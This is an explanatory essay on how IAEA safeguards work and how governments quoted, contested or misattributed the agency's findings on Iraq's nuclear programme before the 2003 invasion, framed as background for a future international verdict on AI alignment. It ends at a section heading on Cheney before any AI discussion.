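# How governments received the IAEA's findings on Iraq and Iran, and what that suggests for a verdict on AI alignment

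## What does the IAEA report, and who decides what it means?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that countries do not turn nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors count uranium and plutonium, take samples and write reports. Governments decide what to do about the reports. By March 2003 the IAEA had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and the United States and its allies invaded that month. Its reports on Iran have figured in arguments over sanctions, the 2015 nuclear deal and the wars of 2025 and 2026. The two cases also bear on whether governments would heed an international verdict on AI alignment. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it.

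### Checking a declaration

Safeguards are the accounting, inspections and monitoring by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Most are required by the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards. These parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the treaty does not limit how far they may enrich uranium.

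Most safeguards agreements are comprehensive, meaning they cover all nuclear material in all of a country's peaceful activities. Iraq and Iran both have one. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are not parties to the NPT, have item-specific agreements that cover only listed materials and facilities, while the five nuclear-weapon states voluntarily place some civilian sites under safeguards. The IAEA can conclude less under a narrower agreement. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, published by Nuclear Engineering International, reports that for India, Israel and Pakistan that year, the IAEA concluded only that the items under safeguards had stayed in peaceful use, which leaves out anything else those countries possess.

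Under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors start from the state's own declaration of what it has and where. They first check whether the declaration is correct. If a plant began the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, received 200 kg and shipped 300 kg, they should find 900 kg. They count containers, weigh some of them, measure the contents and check the seals and cameras left on earlier visits. A discrepancy may come from imprecise instruments, residue in the pipes or diversion, which means moving nuclear material from declared peaceful use to weapons or an unknown purpose.

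A country's records can match the material in its declared stores even if it keeps more material elsewhere. So inspectors must also ask whether the declaration is complete, or whether the country holds undeclared material, meaning material it had a duty to declare and did not. This is much harder than checking that the declaration is correct, because inspectors have to show that there is no such material anywhere in the country rather than work through a finite list. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) traces the modern emphasis on completeness to the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states that already had comprehensive safeguards agreements. Pre-1991 Iraq is the best-known of these states.

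The main remedy was the Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997. Under this supplementary agreement, a state gives the IAEA more information, for instance about its uranium mines, and opens more locations to inspectors. If a state has both agreements in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. To do so, it must find no indication of diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

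In 2024, the IAEA counted 182 states with comprehensive agreements in force, 137 of which also had Additional Protocols, but only 75 received the broader conclusion. For 61 of the states with Protocols, the IAEA could vouch only for the material they had declared. The lack of a broader conclusion is therefore not an accusation. Nor is the broader conclusion proof, since according to the glossary absolute assurance is impossible and the IAEA promises only "credible assurances".

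### Who reports, who votes, who acts

The inspectors belong to the Secretariat, the professional staff under the Director General. Under the IAEA Statute, the organisation's founding treaty, the staff may not take instructions from any government, and member states agree not to influence them. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board, which has 35 member states, decides what the report means in law. The UN Security Council decides whether to impose measures such as sanctions or to authorise force.

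The Secretariat is less separate from the Board than this division of powers suggests. The Board appoints the Director General, with the approval of the General Conference of all member states, and he works under the Board's authority. The Board can also choose the questions he must answer. The IAEA produced *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) because the Board had asked for a comprehensive assessment of possible undeclared material there. The Secretariat also does more than report measurements. A joint statement by France, Germany, Britain and the United States, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), relied on a passage in which the Director General described his inspectors' lack of information and access as "a matter of proliferation concern and compliance". Judging compliance is the Board's role, but he had used the word before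 the Board voted on the statement's draft resolution.

The Board is a political body, and states have disputed its make-up since before it first met. The General Conference elects 22 of the members, with quotas by region. The outgoing Board designates the other 13 from among the states most advanced in nuclear technology. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) recounts the bargaining that produced this arrangement. Israel complained that no other major international organisation picked its governing body by such a tortuous method. India's delegate warned of "a colonial situation" in the atomic age if a few industrial countries dominated the Board. An amendment to enlarge the Board, adopted in 1999, has still not entered into force. A government that wants to call a Board decision unrepresentative can therefore cite seventy years of disputes, whatever the merits of the decision.

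Under Article VI.E of the Statute, each Board member has one vote, and a majority of those present and voting decides most questions. The amount of the budget requires a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, as does any other question for which the Board has chosen, by simple majority, to require one. The Statute does not require two-thirds for a finding against a country, so a simple majority is enough unless the Board has chosen otherwise. Two-thirds of all Board members, or 24, must attend for a meeting to be valid.

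The difference can decide whether a resolution passes. In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Daily Sabah's *Nuclear watchdog refers Iran to UNSC for first time in 2 decades*. One other member had lost its vote under the Statute because it owed two years' contributions. Abstainers are not usually counted as voting, so 14 of the 26 votes cast would have been enough to pass the resolution. If the rule had required two-thirds of the whole Board, the resolution would have failed by one vote.

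Finding a state non-compliant and referring it to the Security Council are separate acts, even though the Statute links them. The Statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, but sets no deadline. The Board had found Iran non-compliant in June 2025, fifteen months before that referral. The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off IAEA assistance, ask for materials back and recommend that the General Conference suspend a member's privileges. Heavier penalties require the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. A referral brings the matter before the Council but does not oblige it to act.

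The Security Council had itself ordered the inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, so the Director General reported to it directly, without needing a Board vote first.

### Three statements about one country

Out of this machinery come three kinds of statement that politicians and newspapers readily run together.

| Statement | Who makes it | What it asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
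| No-evidence finding | Secretariat | Inspectors looked and found no sign of a prohibited activity | Whatever they could not reach or had no time to examine |
| No-assurance finding | Secretariat | The IAEA lacks the information or access to say that a programme is peaceful | Whether anything prohibited is going on |
| Non-compliance finding | Board of Governors, by vote | The state has breached its safeguards agreement | Whether the breach served a weapons programme |

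The IAEA's statement on Iraq was a no-evidence finding, but its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) added that the inspectors had run out of time to complete their overall review. On Iran, Director General Rafael Grossi has used the no-assurance form. He told governments that until Tehran helped to resolve the outstanding questions, the IAEA would "not be in a position to provide assurance" that the programme was exclusively peaceful.

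Arvenia, an invented country, has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and one declared enrichment plant. Inspectors weigh every cylinder at the plant, and the amounts match Arvenia's records. They visit forty other sites and see no weapons work. In a disused warehouse, however, their swabs pick up particles from uranium that Arvenia never declared. Arvenian officials blame contaminated scrap but produce no records to support this, and they refuse inspectors entry to two military workshops.

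The Director General can now truthfully report that inspectors have found no evidence of a weapons programme, and that without access to the records and the workshops the IAEA cannot give an assurance that Arvenia's nuclear programme is peaceful. The Board then votes that Arvenia breached its agreement by failing to declare the warehouse uranium. All three statements are true at the same time. A foreign minister who wants to trade with Arvenia will quote only the first, and one who wants to bomb it will quote only the second or third. This selective citation is hard to catch because the quotations are accurate.

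Ten years later, it might come out that Arvenia's particles did come from scrap and the workshops made radios, or that the workshops held a bomb project. Neither discovery would make any of the three statements false, because none of them was about what Arvenia's leaders wanted.

That restriction is built into the method. To plan inspections, the IAEA maps the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, and its glossary specifies that this analysis does not involve judging whether the state intends to take any of them. The definition of diversion includes removing material for unknown purposes, so inspectors need not establish a motive. Non-compliance means a violation of the agreement, whatever the reason. Inspectors also have nothing to find when a government has decided to build a bomb but has not yet started.

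The Secretariat does comment on what its findings might imply. Grossi has said that the IAEA could not ignore Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium, given its potential implications for proliferation. His remark concerns what the material makes possible. Other governments and their intelligence services judge what a state intends to do with such material, and the case for an attack usually depends on that judgement.

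### From kilograms to "ten weapons"

The enrichment level, which is the percentage of uranium-235 in uranium, recurs throughout the Iranian case. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb, and it makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The IAEA classes uranium below 20% as low enriched and uranium at 20% or above as high enriched. According to AFP's report in Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), the 2015 deal capped Iran at 3.67%, Iran later reached 60%, and a bomb needs about 90%.

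Uranium enriched to 60% is much more than two-thirds of the way to 90%, because enrichment works by removing atoms that aren't uranium-235, and nearly all of those are gone by 60%. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are not. Ignoring losses, reaching 3.67% means removing about 809 of those 993 atoms, reaching 60% means removing about 988, and reaching 90% means removing about 992.

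Before the attacks of June 2025, as The Straits Times reported in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. To turn this into a number of weapons, analysts use the IAEA's significant quantity, which for high enriched uranium is 25 kg of contained uranium-235:

440 kg × 0.60 = 264 kg of uranium-235

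264 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

This is how news reports arrived at "ten weapons". The arithmetic is sound, but the unit is easy to misread. The glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", including an allowance for losses in processing. Its purpose is to set inspection goals. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects that it is often treated as the minimum needed for a bomb. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg where the IAEA uses 8 kg. A skilled designer might therefore get more than ten weapons out of the same stock. Adopting the lower figure would require inspections about twice as often, which makes any change a political fight over money.

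In other respects the figure overstates how close the holder is to a weapon. It counts every kilogram of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium equally, so 1,320 kg at 20% would also count as ten and a half, despite needing considerably more enrichment. Going from 60% to 90% takes working centrifuges and somewhere to run them. The product must then be converted to metal. The IAEA's planning estimate for converting pure compounds of high enriched uranium into finished metal components is one to three weeks, but this assumes that the necessary plants exist, the process has been tested and the non-nuclear parts of the device are ready. It excludes transport and final assembly. Building a warhead that fits on a missile is a further engineering problem, and the weight of uranium doesn't indicate whether the holder can solve it.

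The figure also does not show that a government has decided to build a bomb. The stock would amount to ten significant quantities whether the government holding it had ordered a bomb, wanted only the option of building one, or meant to bargain the uranium away.

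## What did inspectors find in Iraq by March 2003?

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered the IAEA to map and dismantle Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors had failed to detect before the war. In a January 2003 update to the Council, the IAEA (2003) recalled that Iraq had been at or close to success with two methods of enriching uranium, one using electromagnets and the other centrifuges. Its engineers had also made major progress on the bomb itself, though significant obstacles remained. Inspectors found no sign that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material by its own methods.

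Over the following years the IAEA destroyed or removed the equipment, took all the plutonium and highly enriched uranium out of the country, and sealed the remaining uranium. In a comprehensive report to the Council in October 1997, it said it had found no indication that Iraq had made a nuclear weapon or retained any physical capability to produce weapons-usable material in amounts of practical significance. The finding on capability was limited to the physical because demolishing a laboratory does not erase what its staff know. Inspectors also lacked documents on Iraq's progress with weapon design and centrifuges, were unsure how much foreign help it had received, and had no proof that it had permanently abandoned its weapons programme. The IAEA had allowed for these gaps in its long-term monitoring plan and did not count them as unfinished disarmament.

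That monitoring stopped on 16 December 1998. The IAEA relied on the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which dealt with Iraq's other banned weapons, for transport and other support. When UNSCOM pulled out ahead of expected military action, the nuclear inspectors left too. For almost four years they returned only for a yearly check of the sealed uranium, while analysts in Vienna studied satellite images. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, later told the Council that remote analysis could not replace inspections on the ground. He could therefore draw no conclusion about Iraq's nuclear compliance after December 1998, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Briefed by Chief UN Weapons Experts on First 60 Days* (2003). The returning inspectors mainly had to find out whether Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme in their absence.

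### Resolution 1441 and the two inspectorates

Iraq agreed in September 2002 to readmit inspectors. On 8 November the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to meet its disarmament obligations. The Council demanded immediate, unconditional and active cooperation, and gave Iraq 30 days to declare all its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. It also gave inspectors the right to interview anyone privately, inside Iraq or abroad. Inspections resumed on 27 November.

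Two bodies carried out the inspections. The IAEA looked for nuclear work, and the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The Council had created UNMOVIC in 1999 as UNSCOM's successor, and Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, led it. In mid-February 2003 UNMOVIC had about 100 inspectors in Iraq and the IAEA had 15, according to the texts in the Acronym Institute's *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, February 14* (2003).

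UNMOVIC's findings were much less settled. By mid-February its inspectors had found no chemical or biological weapons apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions, but Blix could not reconcile Iraq's accounts of its weapons. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran in the 1980s. An Iraqi air force document gave the figure as 13,000, and the missing bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq also claimed to have destroyed its 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991, but there was no convincing evidence that it had. Blix's experts doubted that anyone could still measure what Iraqis had poured into the ground more than a decade earlier. Blix warned the Council not to conclude that the missing agent existed or to rule it out.

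UNMOVIC had also found a clear violation: Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the 150 km the Security Council allowed. By 14 March, UNMOVIC had supervised the destruction of 65 of the missiles, according to the IAEA's *News Update on Iraq Inspections* (2003).

The nuclear inspectors had found no banned weapons to destroy and had no missing stock of that size to explain. A speaker who cited "the inspectors" in early 2003 could therefore be relying on either of two quite different sets of findings.

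### How the nuclear inspectors worked

Between November 2002 and 17 March 2003, IAEA teams averaging 14 inspectors and other experts carried out 237 inspections at some 148 locations, 27 of them new to the agency. The inspections covered more than 1,600 buildings, and the vast majority were unannounced. In its April 2003 report, the IAEA confirmed that Iraq had given access to every facility requested, including presidential compounds and private homes, without conditions or delay.

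Inspectors first re-established what Iraq had and where, a phase they called reconnaissance. They returned to the old nuclear sites and to several dozen factories that could have supported a new programme. They traced every critical machine tool they had tagged before 1998. At a store near the Tuwaitha nuclear complex, they counted and weighed the sealed uranium and found no discrepancy. They also visited sites where satellite images showed new or altered buildings. Other governments had named eight of these as suspected nuclear sites, and the IAEA found no nuclear activity at any of them. At most of these sites, the equipment had decayed so badly that restarting nuclear work would have required substantial renovation.

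Inspectors also searched between the sites. Work with nuclear material tends to leave traces, and because the Council had forbidden Iraq almost all nuclear activity, even a small trace would have been a lead. Over 75 days they made 125 radiation surveys, mostly with a vehicle carrying detectors that covered about 8,000 km. They also took 91 samples from Iraq's main watercourses. The samples contained radioisotopes from hospitals, where Iraq was allowed to use them, so the IAEA knew the method was sensitive enough to detect real traces.

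Such methods are good at finding an operating enrichment plant but poor at finding a design team, because people can work on a bomb's explosives, electronics and calculations without handling uranium. The IAEA found no sign of weapon development after 1991, but said it would have needed more time to reach a definitive conclusion. The difficulty of detecting design work mattered because a country with a working design could use smuggled material and skip enrichment.

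Inspectors used interviews and paperwork to learn about people and plans. Iraq named 430 key technical staff from the old programme. Fewer than a third of the former centrifuge group still worked at the company that had succeeded it, and the IAEA judged that the core of expertise had largely disbanded. The agency talked to staff during site visits and used its new powers to interview 17 people it had selected, at places it chose. At first they refused to speak without an Iraqi official present. Later they came alone but asked to tape the conversation, and only two agreed to speak in private without a tape. An Iraqi scientist who expected his government to hear the recording had a strong reason to repeat the official account, so the interviews were weaker evidence than the physical checks. The IAEA spoke to three Iraqi exiles abroad, but had not begun taking scientists out of Iraq for interviews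 when the inspections ended.

The paperwork included more than 7,000 pages from the Iraqi authorities, plus about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data that inspectors copied at trading companies and procurement offices. Inspectors were still working through the copied files in April. In January, acting on an intelligence tip, they had also found about 2,000 pages in a scientist's home, mostly about lasers and their use in enrichment. The find suggested that Iraq might be hiding records in private houses. After a detailed review, however, ElBaradei told the Council that the papers concerned activities and sites already known to the IAEA and seemed to be the scientist's personal files.

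### The aluminium tubes

The most contested items were high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 mm across, that Iraq had tried and failed to buy between 2000 and 2002. Such tubes might serve as the spinning cylinders in centrifuges, but Iraq said it wanted them for the bodies of small unguided rockets.

According to Iraq's account, which the IAEA set out in January, Iraq imported 81 mm rockets with aluminium combustion chambers in the mid-1980s and fired most of them in the war with Iran. It bought 160,000 tubes in 1988 and 1989 to make its own copies. The tubes had no anodised coating to protect the aluminium from corrosion, and most spoiled in storage. Iraq salvaged about 20,000 and turned roughly 13,000 into rockets. When it sought more tubes in 2000, it asked for anodised ones because it could not be sure of the storage conditions.

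Inspectors visited the rocket factories and stores, took samples and confirmed that the rocket programme existed, but Iraq could have been making centrifuges too. It had asked suppliers for tubes with very tight tolerances, meaning that their dimensions could differ only slightly from the specification. This was suspicious because a centrifuge shakes itself apart if its rotor is uneven, whereas a cheap rocket did not seem to need such precision. In February the IAEA asked Iraq to explain the tolerances.

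According to CNN's *Transcript of ElBaradei's U.N. presentation* (2003), Iraqi engineers set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a small number of imported rockets. Their first copies worked badly. Several committees worked on the problem over the following years, and each changed the specifications. Iraq supplied design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, which the IAEA compared with its interviews and the samples.

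Much of this evidence came from the Iraqi government, which had a record of deception. But ElBaradei had a second argument that did not depend on Iraq's honesty. The tubes were the wrong shape for centrifuges, and his centrifuge experts thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have managed the "considerable redesign" needed to use them. He concluded on 7 March that Iraq's attempts to buy the tubes were not likely to have been related to centrifuges. The attempts were still illegal, because the Council had banned Iraq from importing arms components, including those for rockets.

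American intelligence agencies had disagreed about the tubes. In their joint National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the CIA and most other agencies treated them as evidence of a revived centrifuge programme. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories employ the government's centrifuge specialists, judged that the tubes were probably not part of one, and the State Department's intelligence bureau accepted that judgement. The IAEA's conclusion therefore matched a view that some US government experts already held.

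### Magnets and explosives

Some centrifuges use strong permanent magnets in the bearing that holds the spinning rotor in place. Iraq had bought high-strength magnets since 1998, and in June 2001 it signed a contract for a line to produce its own. It declared 12 magnet designs. IAEA experts examined samples and drawings and traced earlier purchases to missile guidance systems, industrial machinery, electricity meters and field telephones. None of the declared magnets could go directly into a centrifuge bearing.

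ElBaradei was more guarded about the future. The production line had not arrived, and Iraqi records and interviews indicated that it never would. His experts also thought it was economically reasonable for Iraq to make magnets rather than import them. Yet he told the Council that Iraq probably had the expertise, from its work before 1991, to make magnets suitable for centrifuges. In its April report, the IAEA found that Iraq had not achieved the capability to produce them. The two statements are compatible, since Iraq could know how to make the magnets without having the equipment, but a government could quote either one alone. In April the agency was still making inquiries with the foreign manufacturers Iraq had approached.

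Inspectors could not fully account for Iraq's HMX, a high explosive that can be used to compress the core of a nuclear weapon. In 1998 the IAEA had 228 tonnes of it under seal in Iraq. When inspectors returned, they found about 196 tonnes. Iraq said it had blended the other 32 tonnes into industrial explosives, mainly for quarrying at cement plants. Documents were consistent with this account, and soil and swipe samples confirmed that HMX had been at the sites Iraq named. But inspectors could not measure how much HMX had been in explosives that had already gone off, and ElBaradei warned in February that the IAEA might never reach a final conclusion.

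### The Niger documents

Several governments had given the IAEA documents that appeared to record an agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. If the documents were genuine, it was hard to see an innocent motive for the deal, because Iraq had no permitted use for the uranium.

In late January the IAEA reported "no progress" on the alleged purchase and asked for more specific information. On 14 February ElBaradei said he had recently received some, and on 7 March he announced that the documents were not authentic. The check took less than six weeks even counting from the January report, and the IAEA probably had the documents for only part of that time.

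Investigators obtained real correspondence from various bodies of Niger's government and compared its form, format, contents and signatures with those of the documents that supposedly recorded a uranium sale to Iraq. They concluded that the sale documents were fake, and outside experts agreed. Iraq described a trip that one of its officials had made to Niger and other African countries in February 1999, and suggested that this trip had given rise to the story of a sale.

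Proving the documents false refuted this allegation but did not settle whether Iraq had ever looked for uranium elsewhere. In April, the IAEA called the documents forged and the specific allegations unfounded, but declined to infer that Iraq had never sought to import uranium.

### What changed between January and March

ElBaradei addressed the Council on all these matters on 27 January, 14 February and 7 March. His wording changed over that time, though not always in the same direction. The table draws on the IAEA's written January report, the February text and the United Nations (2003) account of the March meeting.

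| | 27 January | 14 February | 7 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | No evidence that Iraq had revived its weapons programme | No evidence of ongoing prohibited nuclear activities; several issues open | "No evidence or plausible indication" of a revived weapons programme |
| Tubes | Consistent with rockets; unsuitable for centrifuges unless modified | Still exploring whether they were for centrifuges | Not likely to have been for centrifuges |
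| Magnets | Specifications fit the declared uses; inquiry continues | Examining new Iraqi documents | No indication of imports for centrifuges; inquiry continues |
| Uranium | Not enough information | New information to pursue | Niger documents not authentic; no indication of attempted imports since 1990 |
| Time needed | "The next few months" | No period given | "The near future" |

ElBaradei's February statement on the tubes was more cautious than his January one. US Secretary of State Colin Powell had presented the American case to the Council on 5 February, between the two statements, and ElBaradei now raised the question of tolerances, which his January report had not mentioned. By March the IAEA had investigated the question and reached a firmer conclusion than before.

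Adding "plausible indication" in March also strengthened the finding, because an agency can have no evidence of a programme and still hold unexplored leads that point to one. ElBaradei was now claiming that the leads he had followed did not point to a programme either. Cooperation had also improved, "possibly as a result of ever-increasing pressure", as he put it. The first two private, untaped interviews had taken place within the previous ten days.

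ElBaradei had described his central question as whether Iraq had revived its programme or attempted to revive it, but none of the three statements fully answered the second part. His March conclusion covered revival. On attempts, he could say only that there was no indication in the cases of uranium, tubes and magnets. In April, the IAEA acknowledged that it had not finished investigating whether Iraq had tried to restart the programme between 1998 and 2002.

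The IAEA had also never said that it could give "credible assurance" that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme. ElBaradei asked for more time to reach that stronger verdict. In January he called a few more months "a valuable investment in peace because they could help us avoid a war". His conditions were sustained and proactive Iraqi cooperation and no exceptional circumstances. In April the IAEA estimated that it had been two to three months short when inspections stopped. Counted from mid-March, that period would have ended between mid-May and mid-June, which is not far from what "the next few months" meant in January, although a sceptic could complain that seven weeks of work had hardly shortened the wait.

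The inspections stopped because the war was about to begin. ElBaradei said in remarks published by the United Nations (2003) that the US government had advised him late the previous night to pull his inspectors out of Baghdad. The IAEA withdrew them on 17 March, after consulting the Secretary-General and the President of the Security Council. If the inspectors had stayed and given the assurance, it would still have carried some uncertainty, and the agency planned to keep monitoring Iraq afterwards for signs of past or renewed work.

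## How did governments treat the Iraq findings?

Governments were citing the IAEA in the argument over Iraq before its inspectors had returned there. Over the next six months, some quoted only the part of a finding that helped their case. Others contested findings by disputing the evidence, the method or the agency's impartiality. Washington and London eventually overrode a finding, acting against it while knowing what it said. The earliest prominent case fits none of these descriptions, because the IAEA had not made the finding attributed to it.

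### The six-month report

When President George W. Bush met the British prime minister, Tony Blair, at Camp David on 7 September 2002, a reporter asked Bush what new evidence he had of Saddam Hussein's nuclear weapons capability. According to the White House transcript, *President Bush, Prime Minister Blair Discuss Keeping the Peace* (2002), Bush replied that when Iraq finally denied inspectors access, an IAEA report had put the country "six months away from developing a weapon". He added, "I don't know what more evidence we need." Blair had just cited another IAEA report, from that morning, about activity at Iraq's former nuclear sites.

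The agency had issued neither report. Its chief spokesman, Mark Gwozdecky, told the Washington Times that there had "never been a report like that" (Curl, 2002, *Agency Disavows Report on Iraq Arms*). In October 1998 the IAEA had reported something close to the opposite, that it saw no indication that Iraq retained any physical capability to make weapon-usable material in quantities that mattered. Blair's "report" was a set of satellite photographs showing new construction. Gwozdecky told NBC that nothing in them had made the agency suspicious (Weiser, 2003, *A Bigger Lie*).

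The White House changed its explanation more than once. An official first told NBC that "we formed our own conclusions based on the report". Later in September a deputy press secretary said Bush had meant a report from 1991, and offered two newspaper articles from July of that year. One quoted an American expert with the UN's inspectors, who said Iraq had been six months from producing enriched uranium on a large scale. The other said an enrichment plant had been about six months from starting up. Neither article cited an IAEA report or put Iraq six months from a weapon. In August 2003 a spokesman conceded to the Washington Post that Bush had been "imprecise" and said the figure came from US intelligence. In US intelligence estimates, Iraq was six months to a year from a weapon only if it could get enriched uranium or plutonium from a foreign supplier.

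Weiser thought Bush and Blair had lied, but he also relays NBC's claim that a 1991 IAEA report had put Iraq six to 24 months from a weapon, which conflicts with Gwozdecky's denial. Even if NBC was right, such a report would have described a programme that the agency then spent years dismantling, so it could not have supported a claim about 1998, let alone 2002.

This was false attribution rather than selective citation, since no such document existed. It worked because the IAEA's name carried authority and few people checked. CBS News reported Bush as saying that UN inspectors had reached the six-month conclusion, and Curl's correction came almost three weeks after the remark. Gwozdecky's correction didn't help opponents of the war either, because he told Curl that after four years without inspections, anybody who claimed to know Iraq's nuclear situation was misleading people.

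### Two American speeches

On 27 January 2003, the sixtieth day of the new inspections, ElBaradei told the Council that the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. At the same meeting, Blix complained about Iraq's cooperation. Democracy Now!'s *U.N. Inspectors Says Iraq Has No Nukes* described the American and British governments as seizing on this "mixed verdict" to argue that time was running out. Calling it one verdict was selective, because it merged the reports of two inspectorates and the worst of the news concerned chemical and biological weapons.

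Bush gave his State of the Union address the next evening. He said the IAEA had confirmed in the 1990s that Saddam Hussein had an advanced weapons programme, had a bomb design and was working on five ways of enriching uranium, all of which concerned the programme from before the 1991 war. Bush then said that the British government had learned that Saddam had recently sought "significant quantities of uranium from Africa", and that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes suitable for nuclear weapons production. He did not mention that the IAEA had reported the day before that the tubes appeared consistent with rockets and that it had too little information to judge the uranium story. This was a clear case of selective citation, because Bush cited the agency accurately about the old programme but left out its current finding on whether that programme had restarted.

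Attributing the uranium claim to the British let the White House use it without requiring American intelligence to vouch for it. The CIA had persuaded the White House to take a similar claim out of a speech in October 2002. In July 2003, four months after ElBaradei exposed the Niger documents as fakes, the White House and the CIA's director, George Tenet, admitted that the sentence should not have been in the address.

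Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American evidence to the Council on 5 February. The White House transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003), is headed "Denial and Deception". Powell said there was no indication that Saddam had ever abandoned his nuclear weapons programme. ElBaradei had said there was no evidence that Saddam had revived it. Both statements can be true when information is scarce, and they differ mainly in their starting assumptions. Powell's was that the programme of the 1980s was still running unless someone showed it had stopped, while ElBaradei's was that the dismantling of the 1990s had worked unless someone showed otherwise.

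Powell openly contested the IAEA's view of the tubes. He told the Council that experts disagreed and that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but he did not say that the doubters included the US Energy Department's centrifuge specialists. He also argued that Iraq had demanded far tighter tolerances than he would expect for a rocket. This objection was specific enough for the IAEA to investigate, and it did so within a month. Powell left out the claim about African uranium, which Bush had put before Congress eight days earlier.

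### The Council on 7 March

The foreign ministers at the UN Security Council had largely made up their minds by the time ElBaradei gave his strongest statement, that there was "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived programme. The Council's verbatim record shows how each of them responded to it.

Powell began by treating the finding as almost irrelevant. He said the question was whether Iraq's leaders had decided to disarm, and that the answer did not depend on the number of inspectors or how much time they had. Resolution 1441 gave him some support, because it demanded immediate cooperation and Blix had said that morning that Iraq's recent steps did not amount to that. But if the verdict depends entirely on what Iraq's leaders have decided, nothing inspectors report can settle it. Under Powell's standard, each Iraqi concession became evidence of pressure rather than willingness.

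On the nuclear finding, he said that the IAEA had been days away from concluding in 1991 that Iraq had no nuclear programme, and that it was now "reaching a similar conclusion". He welcomed ElBaradei's promise to keep investigating and treated it as a reason not to accept that conclusion yet. He also offered new evidence about the tubes, saying that an unnamed European country had found Iraq shopping for tubes with tolerances at least 50% more exact than was usual for rocket casings. That country's experts thought that unguided rockets could not justify such precision.

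This did not fully answer ElBaradei's account of how Iraqi committees had arrived at the specification, because a specification could be needlessly exact and still be for a rocket. Powell also did not answer the IAEA's point that Iraq could hardly have adapted the tubes for centrifuges, and he said nothing about the forged Niger documents.

Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, did not mention the nuclear finding. "As Mr. Blix and Mr. ElBaradei have reported," he said, Iraq had done everything possible to prevent unrestricted, unrecorded interviews. This was Straw's own, harsher judgement. ElBaradei had just said that Iraq had been forthcoming over the past three weeks, particularly about private interviews, although he thought that scientists might speak freely only outside Iraq. Straw did have grounds for complaint, since only 12 private interviews had taken place and he said that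 Iraqi officials had intimidated everyone involved.

Governments that opposed the war also left out parts of what the IAEA had told them. Joschka Fischer of Germany said that Iraq's nuclear accounts were "plausible and verifiable" and that the agency was confident of reaching final conclusions soon. He didn't mention that the agency was still investigating the magnets, that Iraq probably had the expertise to make magnets suitable for centrifuges, or that many of Iraq's purchasing efforts had broken UN sanctions. Fischer also told the Council that interviews with Iraqi scientists were now being held without monitoring or recording. The IAEA had held only two such interviews, and ElBaradei was still looking for ways to ensure that nobody was listening in.

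In a speech that Scoop carried in February, Dominique de Villepin, the French foreign minister, called the IAEA's progress "a key element". He now told the Council that the agency would soon be able to "certify the dismantlement" of Iraq's programme. ElBaradei had promised only an "objective and thorough assessment", and had warned that uncertainty would remain however credible that assessment was.

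Russia's selectiveness had less to do with the nuclear finding, which Igor Ivanov never mentioned. He talked mainly about access, the missiles that Iraq was destroying and the documents it had handed over. He also said that private interviews were "gradually beginning to become the norm", although 10 of the 38 people Blix had asked for such interviews had agreed. Iraq's ambassador made the strongest claim. According to the United Nations account, he claimed the inspectors had proved that there were no banned weapons. Neither inspectorate had said that about any category of weapon.

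So both camps quoted badly, but they used the quotations to support different policies. France, Germany and Russia were asking for more inspections, which would have exposed their optimism if it was wrong. Fischer and de Villepin wanted a timetable for each unresolved issue, and de Villepin proposed a progress report every three weeks. The American and British position led towards a war that would stop the inspections before anyone could check the claims ElBaradei had disputed.

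### Cheney and the correction

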